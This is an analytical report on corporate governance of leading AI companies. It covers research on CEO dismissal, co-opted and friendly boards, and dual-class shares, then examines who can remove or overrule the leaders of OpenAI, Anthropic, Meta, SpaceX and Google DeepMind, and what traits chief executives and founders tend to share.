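Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, avoided having to decide which departures were forced. They assumed that chief executives who leave when the company's shares are doing extremely well would have left anyway, and used their departure rate as a baseline. If *P* is the departure rate at some lower level of performance and *P*₀ is the baseline, the rate of departures caused by worse performance is

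(*P* − *P*₀) / (1 − *P*₀)

Each year, 7.7% of chief executives left in the tenth of cases with the best share returns relative to their industry, compared with 18.7% in the worst tenth. The formula gives a rate of performance-related departures of about 12% a year for the worst performers. Across the whole sample of large and medium-sized American companies from 1993 to 2011, the rate averaged 4.4% a year, or 38% of all departures. A second method, which allowed for some performance-related departures even among the best performers, put the share at 55%. Earlier researchers had typically classified only 13% to 21% of departures as forced.

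Some of the extra departures must be chief executives who gave up or retired early rather than people the board pushed out. Even so, more chief executives leave because of poor performance than the official firings suggest. Founders were less likely than other chief executives to be openly fired, but Jenter and Lewellen found no sign that founders were less likely to leave because of poor performance.

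### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

A director can meet every formal test of independence and still owe their seat to the chief executive. Coles and colleagues call directors "co-opted" if they joined the board after the chief executive took office. In their sample of S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010, 69% of the directors on an average board were independent, but 47% were co-opted.

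Co-option is the share of a board's directors who joined after the chief executive took office. The higher it was, the weaker the link between poor share returns and the chief executive's dismissal. An increase of one standard deviation, from 47% to 79%, weakened the link by about two-thirds, and on a fully co-opted board it almost disappeared. Chief executives with co-opted boards also received higher pay that was no more closely tied to performance, and their companies spent more on buildings and equipment. The proportion of independent directors explained little of this, and only those who had joined before the chief executive took office seemed to make a difference.

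Co-option rises with a chief executive's time in the job, and those who last a long time may be better at the job. Coles and colleagues therefore removed the part of co-option that tenure could predict, and the results were similar. They also used the new stock exchange rules as a natural experiment. Companies without a majority of independent directors had to appoint more, which made their boards more co-opted for reasons unrelated to the chief executive's performance. Most of the results held, so a rule intended to strengthen boards may have weakened some of them.

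The evidence on dismissals comes from much less data than the full sample. The researchers counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced, and their method could use only companies with at least one such departure, which left 2,152 of roughly 18,000 annual observations.

Researchers also disagree about whether co-option is bad for a company. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, link it to higher pay, poor financial performance and stronger takeover defences. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links it to more innovation, perhaps because chief executives who feel safe in their jobs are more willing to try things that may fail. Both findings could be right, since a board that tolerates failed experiments may also tolerate other kinds of failure.

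The measure does little to help compare founder-led AI companies, because if a founder has run the company from the start, almost every director counts as co-opted, including any directors investors insisted on.

### Why a strict board may learn less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; journal version 2007) explains why replacing friendly directors with strict outsiders can backfire, even if the friendly directors are too lenient.

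In the model, the chief executive learns something about the company's options and decides whether to tell the board. The board then gathers its own information and decides how closely to monitor. If monitoring succeeds, the board chooses the project. Otherwise the chief executive chooses, with the board's advice. Telling the board more improves its advice but also makes it more likely to take over, which the chief executive dislikes.

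Suppose the chief executive values being in charge at 10, gains another 2 from well-informed advice, and gets nothing if the board takes over. These numbers are invented.

| Board | Chance of a takeover if the chief executive stays silent | Chance if the chief executive shares information | Payoff from silence | Payoff from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 5% | 10% | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| Strict | 20% | 50% | 8.0 | 6.0 |

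In the model, the chief executive tells the friendly board everything and the strict board nothing. The strict board overrules the chief executive twice as often, but it lacks the information to know when it should. Shareholders may therefore do better with the friendly board. *Biased Boards* (2024), a later model, also predicts friendly boards where the chief executive starts out knowing much more than the board.

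This could matter a lot for safety testing, because a chief executive who expects the board to block a release has a reason to describe worrying test results vaguely. Directors who don't know which tests the company ran can't easily ask for the results. But the case for a friendly board depends on the chief executive controlling the information, so it is weaker if the testers report directly to the board. The 2005 paper also suggests separating the board's monitoring and advisory roles, as German companies do by having one board to manage and another to supervise. An American company could do something similar with a committee that monitors safety and leaves strategic advice to the other directors.

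### Do founders with voting control misuse it?

Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, studied 503 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003. Directors and executives held an average of 67% of the votes but had a claim to only 39% of the profits. The larger their share of the votes was relative to their share of the profits, the more chief executives were paid and the more acquisitions the companies made that reduced shareholder value. Outside shareholders also valued the company's cash less, presumably because they expected managers to waste some of it, and large capital projects added less to the value of their shares. One would expect these results if insiders used their control for private gain.

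But insiders' votes may not cause the waste. Adams and Ferreira note that the ratio of insiders' votes to their shares can rise either because they have more votes or because they own less of the company. If a founder has 60% of the votes and 40% of the shares, the ratio is 1.5. If the founder's stake falls to 20% and the votes stay the same, the ratio doubles to 3, although the founder is no more powerful than before. Any increase in waste could then come from the smaller stake, as in Jensen and Meckling's example of the manager who buys expensive carpets. The study also didn't try to isolate cause and effect, because the researchers thought there was no credible way to do so.

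Stock returns after listing give a more favourable picture, at least for technology companies. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, calculated the returns to investors who bought shares at the end of the first trading day and held them for up to three years. The table covers American listings from 1980 to 2024 and gives average returns in percentage points above or below two benchmarks.

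| Type of company | Number | Compared with companies of similar size and valuation | Compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | +18.6 | +13.8 |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | −2.4 | −15.4 |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | −12.1 | −17.1 |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | −13.8 | −25.8 |

Dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 points. Outside technology, dual-class companies did badly, though slightly better than single-class ones. A few enormous successes can greatly raise an average over 309 companies. Founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, so these companies might have done just as well without the extra votes.

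Three years may also be too short to see the drawbacks. Adams and Ferreira describe a 2024 study by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, who matched 563 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. Investors initially valued the dual-class companies about 14% more highly relative to their assets, but from the seventh year they valued them less. Only dual-class companies with founder-managers under 49 started with the higher valuation. Using data from 1971 to 2015, Kim and Michaely also found that young dual-class companies had an advantage that disappeared as they aged, while their profit margins, productivity and innovation declined relative to other companies.

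The founder's ideas may matter most when a company is young, and become outdated later. This would also help explain why Ritter's figures differ from those of Masulis and colleagues, since most dual-class companies in the 1990s were family or media businesses rather than young technology companies.

Some companies therefore adopt sunset clauses, which convert the extra votes into ordinary ones after a set time or event. *Riding off into the Sunset* found that newly listed dual-class companies with such clauses outperformed those without them. But in Kim and Michaely's data, most of the clauses took effect only if the controlling shareholder sold or transferred shares, so that shareholder could decide when to give up the extra votes.

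### Does voting control protect a founder's job?

Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, compared dual-class and single-class venture-backed companies that went public between 2002 and 2020. The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after listing at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others. The difference came from acquisitions, which ended more tenures at single-class companies. When the researchers excluded acquisitions, they found no significant difference in tenure.

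Poor performance also appeared to cause a similar share of departures in both groups (66% at dual-class companies and 59% at single-class ones). Chief executives with more votes were no less likely to be replaced, but companies whose venture investors had more votes replaced their chief executives more often, so the voting power of other shareholders may matter.

These results offer limited reassurance. The sample included only 79 dual-class companies, and their leaders often lacked a majority of the votes. Lyft's two founders, for example, together had about 48% when it went public. A founder with an outright majority, such as Zuckerberg, can veto their own dismissal. When such founders leave after bad results, they have presumably agreed to go, perhaps because they own so many shares that a better manager would make them richer. They would not have that reason to leave if their conduct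 were dangerous but profitable.

### Do these restraints protect anyone besides shareholders?

Like the research on pay, nearly all of these studies measure shareholder returns or decisions that affect them, so they can't show whether a board would stop a chief executive from making money in a way that endangered other people. A board that reacts quickly to poor returns might even make a leader more likely to rush when a rival is about to launch. A founder with voting control can resist investors who want a faster release, but can also ignore directors who want more testing.

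Evidence on misconduct is slightly more relevant to whether boards restrain chief executives. Jenter and Lewellen found that departures linked to performance rose sharply around four kinds of corporate misconduct, and that smaller falls in performance were then enough to end a chief executive's career. Boards therefore seem to react to some misconduct, though they may have been reacting to its cost to shareholders. A dismissal after a scandal also comes too late to prevent the harm.

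Directors of a public benefit corporation must consider shareholders, the company's stated public purpose and the people its conduct affects. A director who wants to delay a profitable but dangerous product therefore has firmer legal ground than in an ordinary company. But under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, only shareholders, and not outsiders the product might harm, can sue to enforce this duty. The shareholders suing must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The status also doesn't change who elects the directors, so a founder with a majority of votes can still replace them.

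Nonprofit ownership changes who chooses the directors. A nonprofit with that power, such as the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint people who would accept lower profits for the sake of safety. But many nonprofit boards choose their own successors, so if the directors become too close to the chief executive, there may be no outside shareholders to vote them out. A nonprofit whose wealth is mostly in the company's shares also has a reason to want a higher share price, since it can then spend more on its mission.

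None of the studies described here separates public benefit corporations or nonprofit-owned companies from the rest, so their results can't show whether either arrangement makes leaders more careful. A better test would follow companies before and after they adopted one of these arrangements, compare them with similar companies that didn't, and measure harm directly. The research on option pay used product recalls as a direct but imperfect measure of harm.

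## Who can overrule or dismiss the leader of an AI company?

In November 2023 OpenAI's board was unusually free to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary, so no shareholder could vote the directors out, and Altman had no shares he could use to protect himself. The board fired him on Friday 17 November, but he had his job back four days later.

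### Altman's dismissal and return

The board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman. The other four decided to dismiss Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned from the company that evening. Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. The most important investor was Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board. Talks failed, and on Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group there.

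On Monday, OpenAI's staff wrote to the board that they might follow the two men unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter, although he was one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to stay on the board.

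*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. Fortune says safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason. If the review is right, the episode is good evidence about whether a board can dismiss a popular chief executive, but only indirect evidence about whether it could stop a dangerous model.

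### Why legal authority was not enough

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone keep working for OpenAI.

An employee who resigns alone loses a job and any unvested shares, with little effect on the company. But if seven hundred employees leave together for an employer with enough computers, the company loses most of its staff, and they can continue the work elsewhere. Nadella's offer gave the staff somewhere to go, and the letter showed each of them that the others would go too. Microsoft therefore had a great deal of influence over the outcome, although it had no vote.

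Suppose the directors thought OpenAI's work was worth 100 to its mission with Altman in charge, 120 under a successor if the staff stayed, and 10 if the staff left. These numbers are invented. If *p* is the chance that the staff leave, dismissing Altman is worth

120 − 110*p*

on average, which is more than 100 only if *p* is below about 18%. The directors may have thought on Friday that mass resignations were unlikely. By Monday the staff had told them otherwise. Reversing the decision then made sense even for a director who still thought a successor would be better, so the reversal isn't evidence that the directors had changed their minds about Altman.

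The letter also does not establish what the staff thought of Altman, because they could have signed it for different reasons. Many held equity and were waiting for a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which OpenAI's collapse would have ruined. Others may have admired Altman, or been angry with a board that explained very little.

In Taylor's model of why boards rarely fire CEOs, directors behave as though a dismissal costs shareholders at least $200 million. OpenAI's directors risked losing most of the company's staff. A leader whose staff would follow them to a rival is harder to remove, whether or not they are good at the job.

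A board could prepare for a dismissal better than OpenAI's did by agreeing on a successor beforehand, explaining its reasons to staff on the first day and speaking to major investors early. But the more people it consults, the more likely the chief executive is to hear of the plan and organise against it. Preparation can reduce the risk of a staff walkout but not eliminate it, because several rich companies in the industry would gladly hire a competitor's whole staff.

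### Who can overrule Altman now?

Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its commercial business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a 26% equity stake. The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, a right OpenAI confirmed in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. This right is separate from the Foundation's stake, which would not normally be large enough to let it choose a whole board.

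There are therefore two ways to dismiss Altman against his will. A majority of the commercial company's directors could dismiss him, as in an ordinary company. If they refused, the Foundation could replace them with directors who would.

The Foundation's power adds less than it seems, because many of its directors also sit on the commercial board. If two boards decided independently and each had a 50% chance of acting when it should, there would be a 75% chance that at least one acted. If the same people sat on both, the chance would still be 50%. The overlap also means that some directors who are supposed to put the mission first spend much of their time on the company's commercial plans. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

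Two people are exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, is a director only of the Foundation. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. They can hear or raise concerns that the commercial directors would rather avoid, but they could not replace anyone without the votes of other Foundation directors.

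Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI agreed to these powers in the 2025 memorandum, so they would be harder to withdraw quietly than an internal policy.

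Halting a release is a milder step than firing a chief executive, so the committee could probably use this power more easily. Staff who would resign over Altman's dismissal are unlikely to resign because a model comes out two months late. But under this procedure the committee can object only after management has decided, and only to problems it knows about. Like the strict board in Adams and Ferreira's model, it may learn less than it needs to unless OpenAI's testers report to it directly.

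Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. Aprill considers the agreement with California stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants, but she also pointed out that OpenAI has to publish little about its governance. The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release. This could mean that Altman's decisions have given it no reason to intervene, that management delays doubtful models before the committee has to act, or that the committee is too cautious about using its power.

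### How Anthropic divides the votes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The prospectus it filed in October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of shares, two of which have only one share each.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders, the Founder LLC | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors |
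| A | Public investors, and the founders for their personal stakes | The remaining 49.9% |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in Anthropic. It elects a majority of the board and has had the right to fill four seats since February, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

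The Class F share gives the founders control of everything else that shareholders decide. If every Class A shareholder voted against them, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Issuing more shares would not change this. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the offering and Google 13.4%, but neither has a vote on general matters.

A majority of the founders decides how to use the Class F vote, so any four of the seven are enough (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, their 50.1% is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If Class A shareholders supported a candidate by 70% to 30%, the final result would also be 70% to 30%, so ordinary shareholders would have decided it. The founders will seldom deadlock while all seven take part, because seven yes-or-no votes can't tie, but a deadlock becomes more likely if one leaves or abstains.

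The Class F share disappears if the Founder LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If the same majority rule applies until then, two people could eventually control the founders' vote. Once the share is gone, ordinary shareholders will elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Replacing those directors will take time, because the board will then become staggered, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would still elect the majority of the board.

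### Could anyone remove Dario Amodei?

Dario Amodei is chief executive, a director and one of the seven people behind the Class F share. Different people could remove him from each position.

The board can dismiss Amodei as chief executive. In late October it had six members and one empty seat. Before the listing, common shareholders had elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, who chairs the board. Preferred shareholders, mainly outside investors, had elected Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. These three presumably now hold the seats that the founders control. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and the empty seat was also the trust's.

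A board usually decides by a simple majority of the directors present. If Anthropic's board does too, the trust's directors could dismiss Amodei in some circumstances without anyone else's support.

| Situation | Votes needed | Could the trust's directors do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The six directors all vote | 4 | No, because there are only three of them |
| Amodei stays out of the meeting | 3 of 5 | Yes, if all three agree |
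| The trust fills its empty seat and all seven vote | 4 | Yes, if all four agree |

The empty seat could also affect votes on matters other than dismissal. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned. If the three remaining trust directors had opposed a release during those months and the other directors had supported it, Amodei could have broken the tie.

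If the trust's directors refuse to dismiss Amodei and the trustees disagree, the trustees can remove those directors and elect others. There were four trustees in October, so three of them could do this if they decide by majority.

But there is an exception for one of the trust's four seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, explains that the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for that seat, or the removal of its director if the trust doesn't allege misconduct. In either case, the committee can put the decision to Anthropic's employees.

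Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on that committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, usually requires independent directors to handle nominations, but exempts a company if one party controls the election of its board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power, which therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can challenge the trust.

Because of this exception, the trust can freely choose only three directors if the committee and the employees side with Amodei. On a full board, it would still need a fourth vote to dismiss him, either from the director it had failed to remove or from someone the founders had elected. Anthropic's staff might therefore be able to keep Amodei in his job by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff could keep Altman only by threatening to leave.

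Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Such employees could support trustees who wanted a more cautious leader. But many Anthropic employees own shares in the company and chose to work for Amodei. Giving staff a vote makes it easier to learn what they think without a crisis, but these ties would still keep them from being neutral.

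Amodei could remain a director even if he were dismissed as chief executive. The founders control his board seat, and the trust can't remove him from it. At least four founders would have to vote to remove him. If his sister supported him, that would require four of the other five.

Public shareholders can't remove him from any of these positions as long as the founders together hold a majority. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally won't affect the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote."

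The trust is therefore the only body that could force Amodei out as chief executive against the wishes of the other founders. It would have the legal authority to do so, as OpenAI's board did. But the other founders could leave with him, and rivals would hire them immediately. The trustees would have to estimate the chance of a mass departure, as OpenAI's directors did.

Suppliers could also have influence, even though their shares carry no vote. Several of them finance Anthropic or sell it chips and computing power under contracts that specify when it can draw money and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure the company. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fell due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, which should make it less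 dependent on any one supplier during a dispute about its leadership.

### Who chooses and oversees the trustees?

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Founders can't simply vote the trustees out, but they helped to choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people for such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

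The four trustees in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. All had senior careers outside Anthropic, so they are less likely to depend on it for income or reputation. But none is known mainly for work on AI safety, which the prospectus lists among the trustees' intended areas of expertise. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Trustees without technical experience can still ask hard questions, but they may depend on Anthropic's staff to explain the answers.

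Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced his decisions as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes to join the company has a reason not to offend its leaders, even if the trust gives trustees no financial stake. Requiring former trustees to wait several years before taking a job at Anthropic would reduce this incentive.

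The rules for changing the trust are harder to understand than the rules for electing directors. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. But before the listing, according to loops, converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholder. The charter gave shareholders no other way to override the trust, so loops inferred that any way to dismantle it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

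Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The exception for one of the trust's seats shows how this could happen on a particular question. The founders elect three of the seven directors, and with the employees' help they may be able to keep a sympathetic person in a fourth seat, which would make a majority. But the committee and employees can only reject the trust's choice for that seat, not choose someone themselves, so the founders would need a suitable person to be in it already.

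Limited disclosure makes all of this hard to assess. As late as 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the terms that govern the trust. The prospectus explained much more a few days later. Publishing in full the trust agreement and any agreement about how the trust must vote would let outsiders check whether the trustees are as independent as they appear.

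### Protection from investors and control of founders

Anthropic mainly defends its structure by arguing that investors should not be able to push it into unsafe decisions. In the prospectus, it describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." Two people familiar with the plan said the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

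This arrangement helps protect safety decisions from shareholder pressure. Suppose a safety problem delays a model by six months and the share price falls by 30%. Shareholders in an ordinary company could elect directors who promised to release the model sooner, but Anthropic's shareholders can't. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also gives its directors some legal protection if they put safety ahead of profit.

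But the trust already provided most of this protection. Even without the Class F share, public shareholders could have elected only three of the seven directors. The extra votes still help the founders defeat shareholder proposals and keep hostile investors from winning those three seats. They also guarantee the founders a voice on the board if they fall out with the trustees, but a company that needs protection from impatient investors doesn't necessarily need to protect its founders from everyone else.

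Anthropic's founders have offered evidence that they will use their freedom well. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) describes a letter in which they reserve the option to move more slowly for safety, even if that puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Their example is Claude Mythos, a model they initially held back from wide release because of its cyber capabilities. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the prospectus downplays the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

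The trustees may have influenced the Mythos decision, since they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks. If they did, that is evidence that the leaders listen to the trust, but weaker evidence that the trust could overrule them, because the founders say they were willing to hold the model back. Stronger evidence would be a case in which Amodei wanted to release a model and the trust's directors stopped him, but no such case is publicly known.

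It also isn't clear who would have the final say. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The pre-listing charter required the company to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But Frazier said he had not seen an explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The directors can presumably stop a release if they know about it in time, because they oversee management and can dismiss the chief executive. On paper, though, OpenAI's safety committee has a clearer power to halt a release than any body at Anthropic.

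Independent guardians can also make bad decisions. When Unilever owned the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. After a dispute over sales in Israeli-occupied territory, seven American states withdrew pension investments worth almost $1 billion. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune that the members of such a board could do as they liked and "couldn't easily be removed." He called the arrangement ill-considered and had assumed nobody would copy it.

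Fried's criticism also applies to Anthropic's trustees, since they appoint one another, but it is mainly about harm to the owner. If an AI company's greatest risks fall on the public, some loss to shareholders may be worth accepting to have a body that can say no to its leaders. However, the public can't remove the trustees either. If the trustees become too close to the founders or stop paying attention, governments are the only outsiders with much power to intervene.

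### Meta, SpaceX and Google DeepMind

In practice, Meta's directors can remove Mark Zuckerberg only if he accepts their decision. They could vote to dismiss him, but he could replace them with others who would reinstate him. His stake gives him about 60% to 62% of the votes if all his shares carry ten votes and everyone else's carry one.

He also doesn't have to persuade trustees or a nonprofit before releasing a model.

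Elon Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, where he also has a majority of the votes. SpaceX has no equivalent of OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust that could replace its directors against his will.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, has the least protection of the five leaders. He reports to Sundar Pichai, who can replace him without a shareholder vote. Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, could replace the directors if they acted together, because they control a narrow majority of Alphabet's votes between them, though neither has a majority alone.

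Google DeepMind changed its leader in August 2026 without a crisis like OpenAI's. Hassabis and Pichai described the change as Hassabis moving to a new role, and there is no evidence that Pichai forced him out. Still, it shows that a large company can change the head of its AI unit while staff keep working and releasing models.

Being easy to dismiss doesn't make a leader more careful. Pichai could stop Kavukcuoglu from releasing a model too soon, but he could just as easily refuse him another two months of testing. Whether the power to overrule a leader improves safety therefore depends on what the person holding it wants and what they know about the model.

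The table shows who holds these powers at each company and whether they are known to have used them.

| Company and leader | Who can dismiss the leader | Who can stop a release | Has anyone used the power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Sam Altman | The commercial board, whose directors the OpenAI Foundation can replace | Altman or his delegate; the Foundation's safety committee | The earlier nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023 but reversed its decision within days; no known halt by the safety committee |
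| Anthropic, Dario Amodei | The board, if a majority agrees; the trust elects four of seven directors, with a possible staff vote on one | Management; presumably the board, though its role is not explicit | No known dismissal attempt; Anthropic restricted Mythos, but not in a known dispute between its leaders and the trust |
| Meta, Mark Zuckerberg | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace its members | Zuckerberg; the board, unless he replaces it | No known case |
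| SpaceX, Elon Musk | The board, but Musk can replace its members | Musk; the board, unless he replaces it | No known case |
| Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu | Sundar Pichai | Kavukcuoglu, Pichai or Alphabet's board | The leader changed in August 2026, but there is no evidence of a dismissal; no known case of Pichai or the board overruling a release |

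## How do people come to lead these companies?

When a board decides whether to keep a chief executive, it has very few people to choose from. Most of those who might have led an AI company never reached the point where a board could consider them. Some didn't want to build the technology, and others couldn't raise the money or lost an argument with their co-founders. Each of these stages could favour a different kind of person.

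| Stage | Who drops out | What the stage could favour |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to build the technology | People who think it is impossible, unimportant or too dangerous | Optimism about AI, or about one's own ability to handle it |
| Founding or joining a company | People who prefer a safer career or lack the contacts | Tolerance of risk, technical reputation |
| Attracting money and staff | Founders whom investors and researchers don't believe | Charisma, confidence, very large plans |
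| Surviving internal conflict | People who resign or lose | Persistence, allies, a strong wish to be in charge |
| Being kept by a board | Leaders who lose the directors' confidence | Good results, or enough votes to make the board's opinion irrelevant |

Small advantages can build up over several stages. Suppose 10% of the people capable of building AI have a certain trait, and the trait makes them 20% more likely than others to get through each of the five stages. They are then 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times as likely as others to get through all five, so they make up about 22% of those who reach the top. But a trait that helps at one stage can hurt at another. A founder who wins over investors by promising a great deal may lose a board's trust by doing so.

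### What do chief executives have in common?

The largest study of who becomes a chief executive, *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018), uses Swedish military records to study 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978. The army tested nearly all of them at 18, before their careers began. It measured their height and cognitive ability, and a psychologist interviewed each man to assess qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. About 26,000 of the men ran companies at some point between 2004 and 2010.

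The median chief executive of a large company (assets above about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of the population in cognitive ability and 92% in the psychologist's assessment, and was taller than 74%. He ranked above 95% on a combination of the three, weighted by how well each predicted who would become a chief executive.

For every large-company chief executive, there were more than 100 men in management with a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive. Ability at 18 therefore helps explain who was in contention for the job, but explains little about why one contender got it instead of another.

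Founders scored slightly lower (0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations) than the chief executives of companies without family ties. However, the study identified founders only in family firms, where at least two relatives were owners or directors, and most of the companies were small. Anthropic would count as a family firm because Dario and Daniela Amodei both sit on its board, but there is little reason to expect its founders to resemble those of a Swedish family business.

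*Are CEOs Different?* (Kaplan and Sorensen, 2017) analysed 2,603 assessments of candidates for senior jobs, mostly at American companies owned by private investors. A consulting firm, ghSMART, interviewed each candidate for about four hours and graded them on 30 characteristics. Candidates who scored well on one characteristic tended to score well on others, and four underlying factors accounted for about half of the variation in grades. The most important was general ability. The other three measured whether a candidate leaned towards getting things done or getting on with people, towards charisma or analysis, and towards strategy or detail.

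Candidates for chief executive leaned towards getting things done, charisma and strategy, while candidates for chief financial officer leaned the other way on all three. Selection into the pool of chief executive candidates therefore favoured forceful people, but hiring partly reversed this. Among the people a company considered for the top job, those who got on better with others were more likely to be hired, and an increase of one standard deviation was associated with an 18% higher chance of getting the job.

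Kaplan and Sorensen's earlier research found that execution skills predicted success, so in a summary of the published version they suggest that boards put too much weight on interpersonal skills. That weight could still be reasonable if everyone on the shortlist was already good at execution. The companies had also paid for the assessments, so a favourable report may itself have helped a candidate.

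That problem doesn't affect the evidence on the later careers of people whom ghSMART had assessed for other jobs. About 10% of them went on to become chief executives, usually without ghSMART's involvement, and they tended to have the same profile as earlier candidates for the top job. The effects were modest, even for general ability, the strongest of the four factors. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it were about a fifth more likely to become chief executives, with a chance of roughly 12% rather than 10%.

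The traits companies look for in a chief executive also change. Marginal Revolution's *Have CEOs changed?* (2024) describes a follow-up by Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen with more than 4,900 assessments. After the 2008 financial crisis, both the candidates for chief executive and those hired were less charismatic, less strategic and more focused on execution than before. The typical chief executive of one decade may therefore be a poor guide to whom boards will choose in the next, especially in an industry as new as AI.

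### How do founders differ from other people?

Kaplan and Sorensen's sample included only 33 founders, but those founders scored extremely high on charisma. This fits their need to attract money and staff when a new company has no profits to show investors and little to offer recruits except a persuasive account of the future.

A much larger study, *The impact of founder personalities on startup success* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2023), inferred personality from Twitter posts and compared 4,400 founders who had raised more than $100,000 with 6,685 employees. The founders stood out most for adventurousness, meaning a taste for novelty and new projects. They were also less modest and more energetic. Using personality alone, a computer model correctly identified 77% of the founders and 88% of the employees.

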